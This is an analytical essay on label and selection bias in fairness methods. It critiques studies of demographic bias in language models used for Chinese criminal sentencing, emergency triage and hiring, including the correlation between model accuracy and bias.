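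At each level, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. If men and women with the same degree are equally deserving, these figures fit a process that wrongly rejected one in three deserving women at random. The correct rate for women would then be 41%, and about 14 points of the 44-point gap would be unfair. But if the men were better candidates in some way that the data omit, less of the gap would be unfair, and possibly none. We can rule out from the data that random mislabelling hid equal base rates, because the correct rate would then be 71% for men and at most 41% for women. Choosing among the remaining explanations requires knowledge from outside the data.

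Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe the same problem at Facebook. They note that researchers often mention biased labels but rarely measure the bias, and that without a source of truth, any correction rests on assumptions about the groups. Where Facebook had a more reliable label for comparison, they could estimate whether its human reviewers applied different standards to different groups.

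A few datasets contain both a biased label and a better one. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used data on 856 students that include both people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses, using various methods to make them fairer. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is good evidence for Cooper and Abrams's third premise, since changing only the test label reversed the relationship between fairness and accuracy. But the dataset is small, the guesses were not official decisions, and the actual results may also be somewhat biased.

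### When a fairness constraint recovers the merit rule

If the labels are wrong, a fairness constraint can make a model more correct. Blum and Stangl proved this assuming that the groups have equal base rates, the files are equally informative about both groups, and the wrongful rejections fall randomly among group B's deserving members. In their method, the engineer calculates each group's true positive rate from the biased record and, among the models that have equal rates for both groups, chooses the one that agrees best with that record.

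In the 60% case, the bank approved 250 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the constraint requires the model to approve the same share of each. A model that rejects all of group B must therefore also reject those 250 people in group A, which contradicts the record 350 times. The merit rule approves everyone the bank approved, so it satisfies the constraint and contradicts the record only 150 times. The constraint therefore lowers agreement with the record from 90% to 85% and raises correctness from 75% to 100%.

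This works because group A's correct labels outweigh group B's wrong ones. Let r be group B's share of the applicants and η the share of people about whom the files are misleading. If nobody is missing from the data, the constraint recovers the merit rule when:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

If the files are perfectly clear, η is 0 and the condition becomes 2rν < 1, so the bank must wrongly reject fewer than half of all deserving applicants. If group B were 80% of the applicants, recovery would fail once the bank rejected more than 62.5% of its deserving members, and the best constrained model would reject everyone. Sharma and Deshpande extended the result to files that are more misleading about some applicants than others.

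The wrong fairness constraint can rule out the merit rule. In the 60% case, the merit rule approves 150 of the 400 people the bank rejected in group B and none of the 250 it rejected in group A. Measured against the bank's recorded decisions, the rule's false positive rates are 37.5% for group B and 0% for group A. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, so it excludes the merit rule, even though no other rule classifies everyone correctly.

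Sources differ on demographic parity. Blum and Stangl consider it inadequate, but their worked counterexample concerns deserving people who are missing from the data. If these people are present but mislabelled, the merit rule approves 50% of each group and satisfies parity. With clear files, parity then recovers the merit rule under the same condition, 2rν < 1. Liao and Naghizadeh's experiments also support parity. In their credit-score data, rules that satisfied demographic parity or equal true positive rates on the biased labels still satisfied the same criterion on the correct labels. However, under these rules, the lender raised its threshold for both groups and lost profit as the bias against Black borrowers grew. Liao and Naghizadeh also show that if the bank instead mistakenly approves undeserving people in group A, demographic parity is still reliable but equal true positive rates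 generally are not.

Wick and colleagues tested the idea by generating data without bias, adding label bias, and penalising models for any gap in selection rates. When they scored the models on the original, unbiased data, fairness and accuracy rose together. A reviewer for the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which published the work, objected that all the data were synthetic. Liao and Naghizadeh used real data on incomes and credit, and found that models with fairness constraints were sometimes more accurate than those without, but they too had added the bias by flipping labels at random.

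The weak point of all these results is the assumption of randomness. In the district case, the model that copies the bank approves exactly the people the bank approved. It already satisfies equal true positive rates and equalized odds on the record, so these constraints change nothing. Demographic parity would require a change, such as 50 more approvals in group B. But the bank rejected 300 people there, and agreement with the record doesn't favor the 50 who deserve a loan over the 250 who don't. Officials who discriminate may well be reacting to something visible in the file, such as an address or a school, and then the recovery theorems don't apply.

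### Reweighting the record

An engineer can also correct the training data. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the correct labels satisfy a chosen fairness measure, and that the biased decision-maker stayed as close to them as the bias allowed. It follows that:

correct probability of label y ∝ recorded probability of label y × exp(λ × c(x, y))

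Here c expresses the fairness measure and λ the strength of the bias. The engineer knows c for demographic parity, so only λ is missing, and the following procedure searches for it:

1. Set λ to 0, give every case the same weight and train a model.
2. Compare the model's approval rate in group B with its overall approval rate.
3. If group B's rate is lower, raise λ in proportion to the gap.
4. Give each recorded approval in group B the weight e^λ ÷ (1 + e^λ), and each recorded rejection in group B the weight 1 ÷ (1 + e^λ).
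5. Train a new model on the weighted cases and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In the 60% case, the weights reach 0.62 and 0.38 when λ is 0.5. The 100 approvals of deserving people in group B then count as 62 and the 150 rejections as 57, so the new model approves all 250. The undeserving have no recorded approvals, so the model still rejects them, and the gap closes. The procedure never changes a label, which Jiang and Nachum regard as a legal advantage because a court might view training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

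Blum and Stangl describe a shortcut that uses one fixed weight. If base rates are equal, approval rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B imply that the bank rejected 60% of group B's deserving members, and each recorded approval in group B should count four times. Among 250 deserving members of group B, the 100 approvals then count as 400 and outweigh the 150 rejections. This corrects yes-or-no decisions but not scores, since a deserving person in group B would score 400 ÷ 550, or 0.73, instead of 1.

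Jiang and Nachum tested their method on images of handwritten digits, after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Ordinary training on the altered labels produced a model that identified 88.2% of the test digits correctly. Accuracy was 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% with training on the correct labels. However, they gave the algorithm the proportion of digits that should be 2s (10%), and a bank doesn't know the equivalent figure for its applicants.

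On the COMPAS data, reweighting for demographic parity cut the disparity from 0.20 to 0.02 and raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. Nobody can say how much of that increase is a real loss of accuracy, partly because such data use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the groups do reoffend at different rates, the method's main assumption is false and reweighting may make predictions worse.

Reweighting can't help in the district case either, because the district has no recorded approvals to give more weight to. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) instead selects training cases that seem less affected by label bias. Earlier versions of this method needed a set of clean labels, but this one uses a zero-shot model's predictions in their place. In the paper's experiments, it gave more accurate results than the alternatives, but it is unlikely to remove a bias that the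 zero-shot model shares.

### Missing people and missing outcomes

Unlike label bias, selection bias leaves the labels correct but omits some people from the data, at a rate that depends on their group and label. Favier and colleagues suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible example. The tax authority's fraud data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more likely to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence.

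The two problems need different remedies. Suppose the bank's staff discourage 150 deserving people in group B from ever applying, and the bank decides all other cases correctly. Its files on group B then contain 100 deserving people and 250 undeserving ones, and ordinary training produces the merit rule. That rule approves 29% of the group B applicants in the files, compared with 50% in group A. To satisfy demographic parity, the model would have to approve undeserving people in group B or reject deserving people in group A.

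Favier and colleagues prove that this overshooting is a general problem. Overshooting explains why most of the fairness methods that Wick and colleagues tested failed under selection bias. The method that did not fail measured the gap between groups on a separate, unbiased set of people without labels, and the NeurIPS reviewer questioned where anyone would find such a set.

Selection bias can also distort ordinary training if the files don't clearly show who is deserving. Suppose that of every nine people in group B who look deserving, six are and three are not. If two-thirds of the deserving ones are missing from the training data, two deserving people remain for every three undeserving ones, and the model rejects everyone in the group who looks deserving.

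The two biases can cancel out in the recorded approval rate. Suppose 50 of 200 people in group B are deserving, the bank mislabels 25 of them, and 100 of the 150 undeserving people are missing from the data. The record then contains 25 approvals among 100 people. This 25% rate matches the true share of deserving people in the group, so Blum and Stangl's reweighting makes no correction, although half of the deserving people have the wrong label.

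A lender can train on repayment instead of its own past decisions, but only the people it approved have a repayment record, a problem known as selective labels. The usual correction weights each of these people by 1 divided by their chance of approval. In the 60% case, the bank approved 40% of group B's deserving members, so each one counts 2.5 times and the 100 approved represent all 250. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that this correction becomes unstable when the chance of approval is small. If it is 1%, one borrower represents 100 people, and whether that borrower happens to repay can change the result.

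In the district where the bank never lends, the chance of a loan is zero, so no weight can help. Liao and Naghizadeh regard wrongful rejections as one of the hardest kinds of bias to correct, because the lender never finds out about them.

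## Chinese sentencing cases: the finding that more accurate models show more bias

In theory, a model that matches unfair decisions more closely can become less fair. In *LLMs on Trial* (July 2025, ICLR 2026), Hu and colleagues report evidence that this happens with language models. They had models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' tended to show bias on more attributes, such as the defendant's wealth or the judge's age. The researchers conclude in their abstract that "more accurate predictions exacerbate biases".

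Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models show more bias, but this correlation doesn't show that accuracy caused the bias. They counted the statistically significant biases in each model, and this count tends to be lower for a model whose answers vary at random. Such a model is often less accurate too, so the correlation could appear even if every model were equally biased.

### How the test changes one fact at a time

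Hu and colleagues built a dataset called JudiFair from 1,100 court judgments. The judgments came from LEEC, an earlier collection of 15,919 Chinese judgments in which more than 40 legal experts had marked facts that might influence a sentence. For JudiFair, the team chose 65 attributes that normally should not affect a sentence:

| | Personal characteristics | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| The crime | 21, such as the defendant's sex or the victim's religion | 4, such as the season or time of day |
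| The procedure | 27, such as the judge's age or the defence lawyer's wealth | 13, such as the level of the court |

These attributes have 161 possible values in total, and 1,100 judgments with 161 values each make 177,100 versions of the case facts.

To test the defendant's sex, the researchers put "Defendant is male" into the case, then replace it with "Defendant is female" and leave everything else unchanged. The model receives each version in a separate query, so it cannot compare them. The researchers instruct the model to follow the inserted sentence if other facts in the case contradict it. They exclude cases in which the law makes the tested attribute relevant, such as crimes by officials when they vary the defendant's occupation.

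The prompt tells the model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law. The model must assume that any sentencing factor the case doesn't mention, such as remorse or surrender, does not exist. It then gives the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months, without explanation.

The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most are small or mid-sized. The main analysis covers 15 of them at a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model almost always picks the most likely next word.

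### The three measures

Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when an attribute changes. If p is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes for one attribute, and w is the number of usable judgments for that attribute, then:

inconsistency = Σ (w × p) ÷ Σ w

If changing the defendant's sex alters the sentence in 10% of 1,000 judgments, and changing the court's level alters it in 30% of 500, the inconsistency is (100 + 150) ÷ (1,000 + 500), or 16.7%. This measure combines random variation with bias, since both can change the sentence.

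To isolate bias, which here means a counterfactual effect in a consistent direction, Hu and colleagues fit a regression for each attribute:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ αⱼ Treatedⱼ + Σ βᵢ IDᵢ + ε

Treatedⱼ is 1 if the case has value j of the attribute (say, a female defendant) and 0 if it doesn't. IDᵢ is 1 for every version of judgment i, so each judgment gets its own constant, the fixed effect βᵢ. This accounts for everything that the versions of a judgment have in common, including how serious the crime was. α is then the average difference between versions of the same judgment.

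For example, suppose a model gives a thief 24 months and a robber 120 months when both are men, and 24 and 108 months when both are women. The differences in logarithms are 0 and −0.104, so α is −0.052, meaning women's sentences are about 5% shorter. Because of the logarithm, a 10% change counts equally in a short sentence and a long one.

One value of each attribute serves as the reference, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons per model. Hu and colleagues call an effect significant if its p-value is at most 0.1, so about 10 of the 96 comparisons would be significant by chance in a model with no bias. They therefore calculate how likely chance alone is to produce at least k significant results among N comparisons:

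p = Σ from l = k to N of C(N, l) × τˡ × (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ˡ

Here τ is the significance threshold, and C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons out of N. They also ran this test with a threshold of 0.05.

Their third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, is whether a model's predictions are further from the court's sentences for some groups than for others. It uses the same regression, with the absolute error in months in place of the log sentence. In practice it overlaps with bias. Hu and colleagues found that the models were generally much harsher than the courts, and lengthening a prediction that is already too long increases its error. For example, in Gemini Flash 1.5, making the defendant female lengthened the predicted sentence by 11% and increased the error by 7.4 months, while making the defendant a member of an ethnic minority shortened the predicted sentence by 12% and reduced the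 error by 7.3 months.

### How much bias the models showed

The table shows the results at temperature 0, from the most accurate model to the least. The third column gives the number of attributes, out of 65, that had at least one significant effect on the sentence.

| Model | Average error (months) | Biased attributes | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 46 | 22 | 55% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 39 | 17% |
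| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 57 | 33 | 10% |
| Nova Lite | 58 | 23 | 19% |
| Mistral Nemo | 59 | 25 | 12% |
| GLM 4 | 60 | 27 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 26 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62 | 30 | 14% |
| LFM 7B | 62 | 26 | 19% |
| Nova Micro | 68 | 24 | 22% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 70 | 19 | 19% |
| GLM 4 Flash | 73 | 26 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 25 | 12% |
| LFM 40B | 111 | 12 | 59% |

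Fourteen of the 15 models had a larger number of significant effects than chance can plausibly explain. The exception was LFM 40B, where chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme about a quarter of the time. Fourteen models also showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

The evidence that these models are biased is convincing. Hu and colleagues repeated the bias analysis with other ways of calculating the uncertainty, with life and death sentences converted into months, and without cases filed before 2014, when Chinese courts published judgments less systematically. The counts changed little, and Phi 4's stayed between 36 and 39.

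Most of the significant effects are modest, between about 1% and 10% of the sentence. A 3% effect changes a five-year term by slightly less than two months. A few effects are much larger. For example, LFM 7B gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan.

Personal characteristics produced more bias than other attributes, but the level of the court and restrictive measures before trial, such as detention, were among the most frequent sources of bias. A model's release date, size and country of origin were not significantly related to its number of biased attributes.

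### Do the biases resemble those of the courts?

Hu and colleagues write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. Their best evidence is the effect of court level, since higher courts are associated with more serious crimes in court records. Moving the case to a high court had a significant effect in 11 models, lengthening the sentence by 2% to 10% in all of them.

The evidence on sex is much weaker. The detailed results list significant effects of the defendant's sex for nine models, and six of these gave women longer sentences. Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5 7B gave women sentences that were 11% longer. The other three models, GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Phi 4, gave women sentences that were 3% to 4% shorter. These results conflict with the main text, which says that models that react to the defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently, as in earlier research. The earlier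 research that Hu and colleagues cite here examined jurors' decisions in a child sexual abuse case, so it is also a poor match for these sentencing cases.

Hu and colleagues make a similar claim about household registration, the Chinese system that ties each person to a home area. Earlier research found that Chinese courts gave harsher sentences to migrants from the countryside, and they report that the models did the same. However, the attribute in JudiFair is whether the defendant is registered locally or in another province, which does not show whether the defendant comes from the countryside. The detailed results are also evenly split, as GLM 4 and Phi 4 gave defendants from another province longer sentences, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave them shorter ones.

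### The correlation with accuracy

Hu and colleagues compare each model's number of biased attributes with their other measures. They report p-values but not correlation coefficients, which can be calculated from their results for the 15 models. A coefficient of −1 or 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Biased attributes compared with | Correlation | p-value |
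|---|---|---|
| Average error in months | −0.70 | 0.004 |
| Average percentage error | −0.67 | 0.006 |
| Inconsistency | −0.62 | 0.013 |
| Attributes with imbalanced inaccuracy | 0.60 | 0.018 |

The first two rows are the basis for the claim that accurate models are more biased. To explain these results, Hu and colleagues suggest that learning patterns from real judicial data makes models more accurate but also more biased. They relate this to an "accuracy-equity trade-off" that Desiere and Struyven (2021) described in software for classifying jobseekers.

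The correlation between error and bias depends heavily on individual models. LFM 40B has by far the largest error and the fewest biased attributes. Without it, the correlation weakens from −0.70 to −0.42, and the p-value rises to 0.14. Leaving out Phi 4 as well weakens the correlation to −0.18. DeepSeek R1-32B is the most accurate model but has fewer biased attributes than average, and leaving out only it and LFM 40B gives a correlation of −0.65. Fifteen models are too few to establish whether more accurate models tend to show more bias.

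The 15 models also come from only nine developers, six of which supplied two models each. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the 15 observations are not independent, and the p-values probably understate the true uncertainty.

### Did accurate models learn more from the courts?

If Hu and colleagues' explanation is right, the more accurate models have learned more of the courts' habits. Their study doesn't test this directly, because they used existing models and didn't train any on sentencing decisions. Some of the models may have been pre-trained on many Chinese judgments and others on very few. Without knowing how many each model was trained on, nobody can tell whether exposure to judgments made a model more accurate, more biased or both.

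None of the models predicted the courts' sentences well. The average error was 65 months, or 219% of the actual sentence. A prediction that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so some predictions must have been several times as long as the actual sentence. The prompt may have contributed, since its sample answer was 180 months for intentional homicide.

When most predictions are too long, a model can be more accurate just by predicting shorter sentences. Suppose courts imposed 12, 24 and 60 months. A model that triples every sentence has an average error of 64 months, while one that doubles every sentence has an average error of 32. The second model has half the error, but the two follow the courts' pattern equally well. The differences in error between the 15 models may therefore have little to do with how much each one learned about judges.

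Another problem for the explanation is that Chinese judgments don't normally record 29 of the 65 attributes. These are the personal characteristics of the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer, and anyone's sexual orientation. Phi 4 showed bias on the most attributes, 39, and 20 of those are among the 29. If judgments never mention the judge's savings, a model can't learn from them that judges without savings impose different sentences. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that biases of this kind may come from elsewhere, but they include them in the count they correlate with accuracy.

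The learning explanation may still hold for some attributes, such as the level of the court. It would be more convincing if more accurate models showed more bias specifically on attributes that judgments record, and in the same direction as the courts.

### How random variation can hide bias

An effect's significance depends on its size and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the test. An effect of 2% with a standard error of 0.5% is four standard errors from zero, and its p-value is below 0.001. The same 2% effect with a standard error of 2% is one standard error from zero, and its p-value is 0.32. Only the first effect adds to a model's number of biased attributes.

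Three hypothetical models are equally biased. In every model, each of 40 attributes changes the sentence by exactly 2%, with one comparison per attribute. At the 10% threshold, an estimated effect must be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero to be significant.

| Standard error | Smallest significant effect | Chance of detecting a 2% effect | Expected number detected out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
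| 0.5% | 0.8% | 99% | 40 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 64% | 26 |
| 2% | 3.3% | 26% | 11 |

The models have identical biases, yet the expected counts range from 11 to 40. The real counts range from 12 to 39.

Random variation can also increase a model's error. Suppose a court imposed 24 months. A steady model always answers 30 months, while an erratic model answers 18 half the time and 42 the other half. Both answer 30 on average, but the steady model's average error is 6 months and the erratic model's is 12. The erratic model therefore looks less accurate. It also looks less biased, because its larger standard errors make fewer biases statistically significant. If the models in a study differ mainly in how erratic they are, accuracy and the number of significant biases will rise together, regardless of what the models have learned from courts.

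The actual results contain differences of this size. When the victim was female instead of male, GLM 4's sentences were about 1% longer (p = 0.023), which implies a standard error of about 0.5%. DeepSeek R1-32B's were about 5% longer (p = 0.038), which implies a standard error of about 2.5%. For this attribute, an effect had to reach only 0.8% to be significant for GLM 4, but 4% for DeepSeek R1-32B. The two biases also count equally, although DeepSeek's was about five times as large.

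LFM 40B fits this explanation well. It was the most inconsistent and least accurate model, and it had the fewest biased attributes. DeepSeek R1-32B was nearly as inconsistent and also had fewer biased attributes than average, even though it was the most accurate model.

However, random variation may not explain the whole correlation. The correlation between error and biased attributes is still about −0.65 after controlling for inconsistency. Inconsistency is a crude stand-in for random variation, because it ignores how much the sentence changes and includes changes that bias causes. Even so, this result is a reason not to treat the noise explanation as proven.

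Another possibility is that some models are more sensitive to the details of a case. A model that answered "36 months" every time would have no bias but poor accuracy. A model that responds to more details may get closer to the courts' sentences, but it may also respond to details that should make no difference. This would produce a real link between accuracy and bias even if the courts' decisions were fair.

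### What happens at a higher temperature

Hu and colleagues also ran models at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers more random. Their summary tables cover 12 models at both settings:

| Average of 12 models | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in months | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| Inconsistency | 22.5% | 67.6% |
| Biased attributes | 25.7 | 14.8 |

Changing the temperature reduced the number of biased attributes by more than 40% but hardly affected accuracy. Phi 4's count fell from 39 to 12, while its error rose only from 48 to 51 months. Temperature doesn't alter what a model has learned, so the fall can't mean that Phi 4 lost biases it had picked up from court records.

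The size of the fall is less certain than the summary tables suggest. A more detailed table gives somewhat higher counts at temperature 1 and includes three more models (GLM 4, GLM 4 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B), whose counts rose. In that table, the average for all 15 models fell from 25.8 to 20.1.

Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may mask bias, which is essentially the noise explanation. They apply it to temperature and to the correlation with inconsistency, but not to the correlation with accuracy. They calculated the correlation with accuracy only at temperature 0, and it is much weaker at temperature 1. For the 13 models in the summary table, the correlation between error and the number of biased attributes is −0.16, far from significant. The correlation between inconsistency and the number of biased attributes is −0.65, mainly because the two Gemini models were the most consistent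 and had the highest number of biased attributes.

A higher temperature could also reduce the bias itself. Suppose a model gives 36 months a probability of 51% and 48 months a probability of 49% for a male defendant, and the reverse for a female defendant. At temperature 0 the model always picks the more likely answer, so the woman's sentence is 12 months longer. At temperature 1 it picks each answer according to its probability, and the average difference is about a quarter of a month. The published counts aren't enough to determine how much of the fall comes from smaller biases and how much from larger standard errors.

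This uncertainty matters to anyone who uses the count to choose between models. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a free toolkit for developers, lawyers and the public that requires no coding. A user connects a language model, and the toolkit runs it on the JudiFair cases, fits the regressions and reports the same three measures. Users can also add their own attributes.

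Xue and colleagues demonstrated JustEva on GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5. The results are identical to those in *LLMs on Trial*, so they are not an independent replication. The toolkit is useful for finding out whether a model reacts to facts that should be irrelevant. It is less suitable for ranking models, because a developer might be able to lower a model's bias count just by raising its temperature.

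### How to separate the explanations

A better comparison would estimate how large each model's biases are. The average squared effect is a natural starting point, but random variation inflates it. Researchers can subtract the inflation:

average squared true effect = average squared estimate − average squared standard error

In the invented example with a true effect of 2%, the model with a standard error of 0.5% has an expected squared estimate of 4.25, and subtracting the squared standard error, 0.25, leaves 4. The model with a standard error of 2% has an expected squared estimate of 8, and subtracting 4 also leaves 4. In both cases, the square root is the true effect of 2%. Hu and colleagues could make this correction without rerunning any models, because their regressions already produce an estimate and a standard error for all 96 comparisons. If the corrected bias no longer rises with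 accuracy, random variation probably caused the original correlation.

Researchers could also ask each model to sentence the same case many times and average the answers. To reduce a standard error from 2.5% to 0.5%, they would need about 25 times as many answers, assuming all the uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. This would be expensive for 177,100 case versions, but testing a smaller set of attributes would be enough.

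To find out whether models learned their biases from courts, researchers would need to measure the courts' own disparities. LEEC includes the sentences courts imposed and many of the defendants' characteristics, so a regression could estimate, for example, how much longer sentences are for defendants from another province after accounting for the crime. Researchers could then check whether accurate models reproduce these disparities more closely than inaccurate ones. They should measure accuracy by how well a model ranks cases from lenient to severe, so that a model doesn't score better for being less harsh overall.

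Comparing different models can't establish that greater accuracy makes a model more biased. A direct test would train one model on court sentences in stages and repeat the test of changing case facts after each stage. If the model is learning the courts' biases, its bias should grow on attributes that judgments record, and in the same direction as the courts' disparities. Training should have much less effect on how it responds to the judge's savings, which judgments don't record.

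## Comparisons of untrained models in triage, hiring and sentencing

Hu and colleagues found that more accurate language models showed more bias in Chinese sentencing, but this pattern doesn't recur consistently in triage and hiring. The most accurate models in those areas include some of the most biased and some of the least biased. The general-purpose models in these comparisons received instructions and a case, but no training on the task. Most of the studies tested too few models, or models too similar in accuracy, to rule out a correlation.

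### Emergency triage

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews gave five models 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records. The two versions in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews invented first names to match each patient's sex and race. When a model rated one version less urgent than the other, this counts as a flip against that version. The last column shows flips against the female version minus flips against the male version.

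| Model | Agreement with nurses (κ) | Flip rate | Flips against female version per flip against male version | Net flips against female version, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

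The model that agreed least with the nurses looks the most biased by flip rate, which is the opposite of the Chinese pattern. The direction of the flips does resemble that pattern, because the two models that agreed best with the nurses were the two that clearly disadvantaged women. Young and Matthews point out that an ordinary accuracy test would recommend these two models. However, DeepSeek, one of the two, ranks second in agreement only when it is measured by kappa, since GPT-4.1-Nano matched the nurse's exact level slightly more often.

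Five models are too few to establish whether kappa and flip rate are related. The correlation between them is −0.57, but it becomes 0.43 without Nemotron. With five models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

The flip rate is also partly random. In another part of the study, Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. A model that always answers the same question the same way would never flip on these pairs. Gemini flipped in only 0.5% of them, but DeepSeek flipped in 11.9%, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. Those three flipped about as often as they did when the patient's sex differed, or more often, so most of their flips may have had nothing to do with sex. Young and Matthews treat the flips as sensitivity to gender, but they reran identical cases only on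 Gemini.

Random flips should go against each sex equally often, so they can't explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15, and the net figure is therefore a better measure of bias. The net figure doesn't follow accuracy closely either, since Nemotron's net bias against men is about as large as Gemini's against women.

It is unclear whether the models learned these biases from hospitals. DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the female version and 10 against the male version. This fits earlier research on how hospitals treat women with heart problems. Gemini's pattern by age fits less well. Its ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, while an earlier study of heart attacks found the largest gap in deaths between women and men among younger patients. But nurses' triage levels could follow a different pattern from deaths.

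Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested seven models on a public sample of records from the same hospital. They presented each patient under 12 identities (two sexes by six racial groups) and averaged the urgency levels that each model assigned to each identity. They also asked four of the models to reason step by step. The table shows the gap, in triage levels, between the identities that each model rated most and least urgent.

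| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces bias. With reasoning, the gap shrank in all four models, but differences by race remained statistically significant in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The gap was only 0.07 for o3-mini, which reasons before answering by default, and none of its differences were significant. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had gaps just as small without step-by-step reasoning.

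Reasoning had worse effects in *EQUITRIAGE*, where step-by-step prompts lowered kappa in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. The fifth, Gemini, put 93% of patients at level 1, so few flips were possible. With DeepSeek, the net disadvantage to the female version roughly doubled, from 4 to 9 pairs in 100, because the rise in its flip rate to 57.5% outweighed the fall in its ratio from 2.15 to 1.35.

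Lee and colleagues reported accuracy for only two of their seven models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and which one was more accurate depended on who supplied the labels. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.56 against the Boston nurses' levels and o3-mini had 0.37, so the less biased model was much less accurate. On Korean hospital cases that three experts had relabelled, o3-mini had 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.60. Mistakes in the nurses' levels could explain the reversal. However, the Korean files also contained more information, and GPT-4o was more accurate on practice cases from the ESI handbook, which have the most reliable labels.

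The direction of the biases is another reason to doubt that the models simply copied nurses. No model ever rated White men the most urgent group, and with plain prompts three of the seven models rated them least urgent, in one case tied with Asian men. In the California records, Sax and colleagues found that nurses more often underestimated the urgency of Black patients. Lee and colleagues suspect that the later training developers use to align models with human values caused the difference, but they did not test this.

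Larger models are not reliably less biased. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase about a child's background to each of 352 emergency cases. Phrases about race or language changed the answer in 19% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and in 23% for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion. For MedGemma, a family of medical models, they changed the answer in 13% of cases for the smallest version tested and 72% for one of the largest. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained on nurses' triage levels changed its answer least often.

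These figures overstate the effect of race and language, because adding any phrase can change an answer. Adding "White" to the case changed the smaller Qwen model's answer 16% of the time, and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed it 19% of the time. The difference between those two rates indicates racial bias better than either rate alone.

### Hiring

The strongest claim that accuracy and fairness go together comes from Eightfold.ai employees testing their company's own hiring model, Match Score. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Match Score with nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real applications. It counted a candidate as successful if the employer offered an on-site interview or a job.

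The hiring comparison measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. It measured fairness by the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio, sex | Impact ratio, race |
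|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had by far the most equal selection rates by race, although GPT-4o's rates were more equal by sex. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Match Score's results do show that the two don't always conflict, at least by this measure of fairness.

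However, Match Score's higher accuracy may be weak evidence that it better identifies who would do the job well. Eightfold trained Match Score on hiring data, so it had an advantage in predicting hiring decisions. The applications also came from Eightfold's audit data, so recruiters may have seen Match Score's ratings before deciding whom to interview, in which case the recorded decisions partly reflect those ratings.

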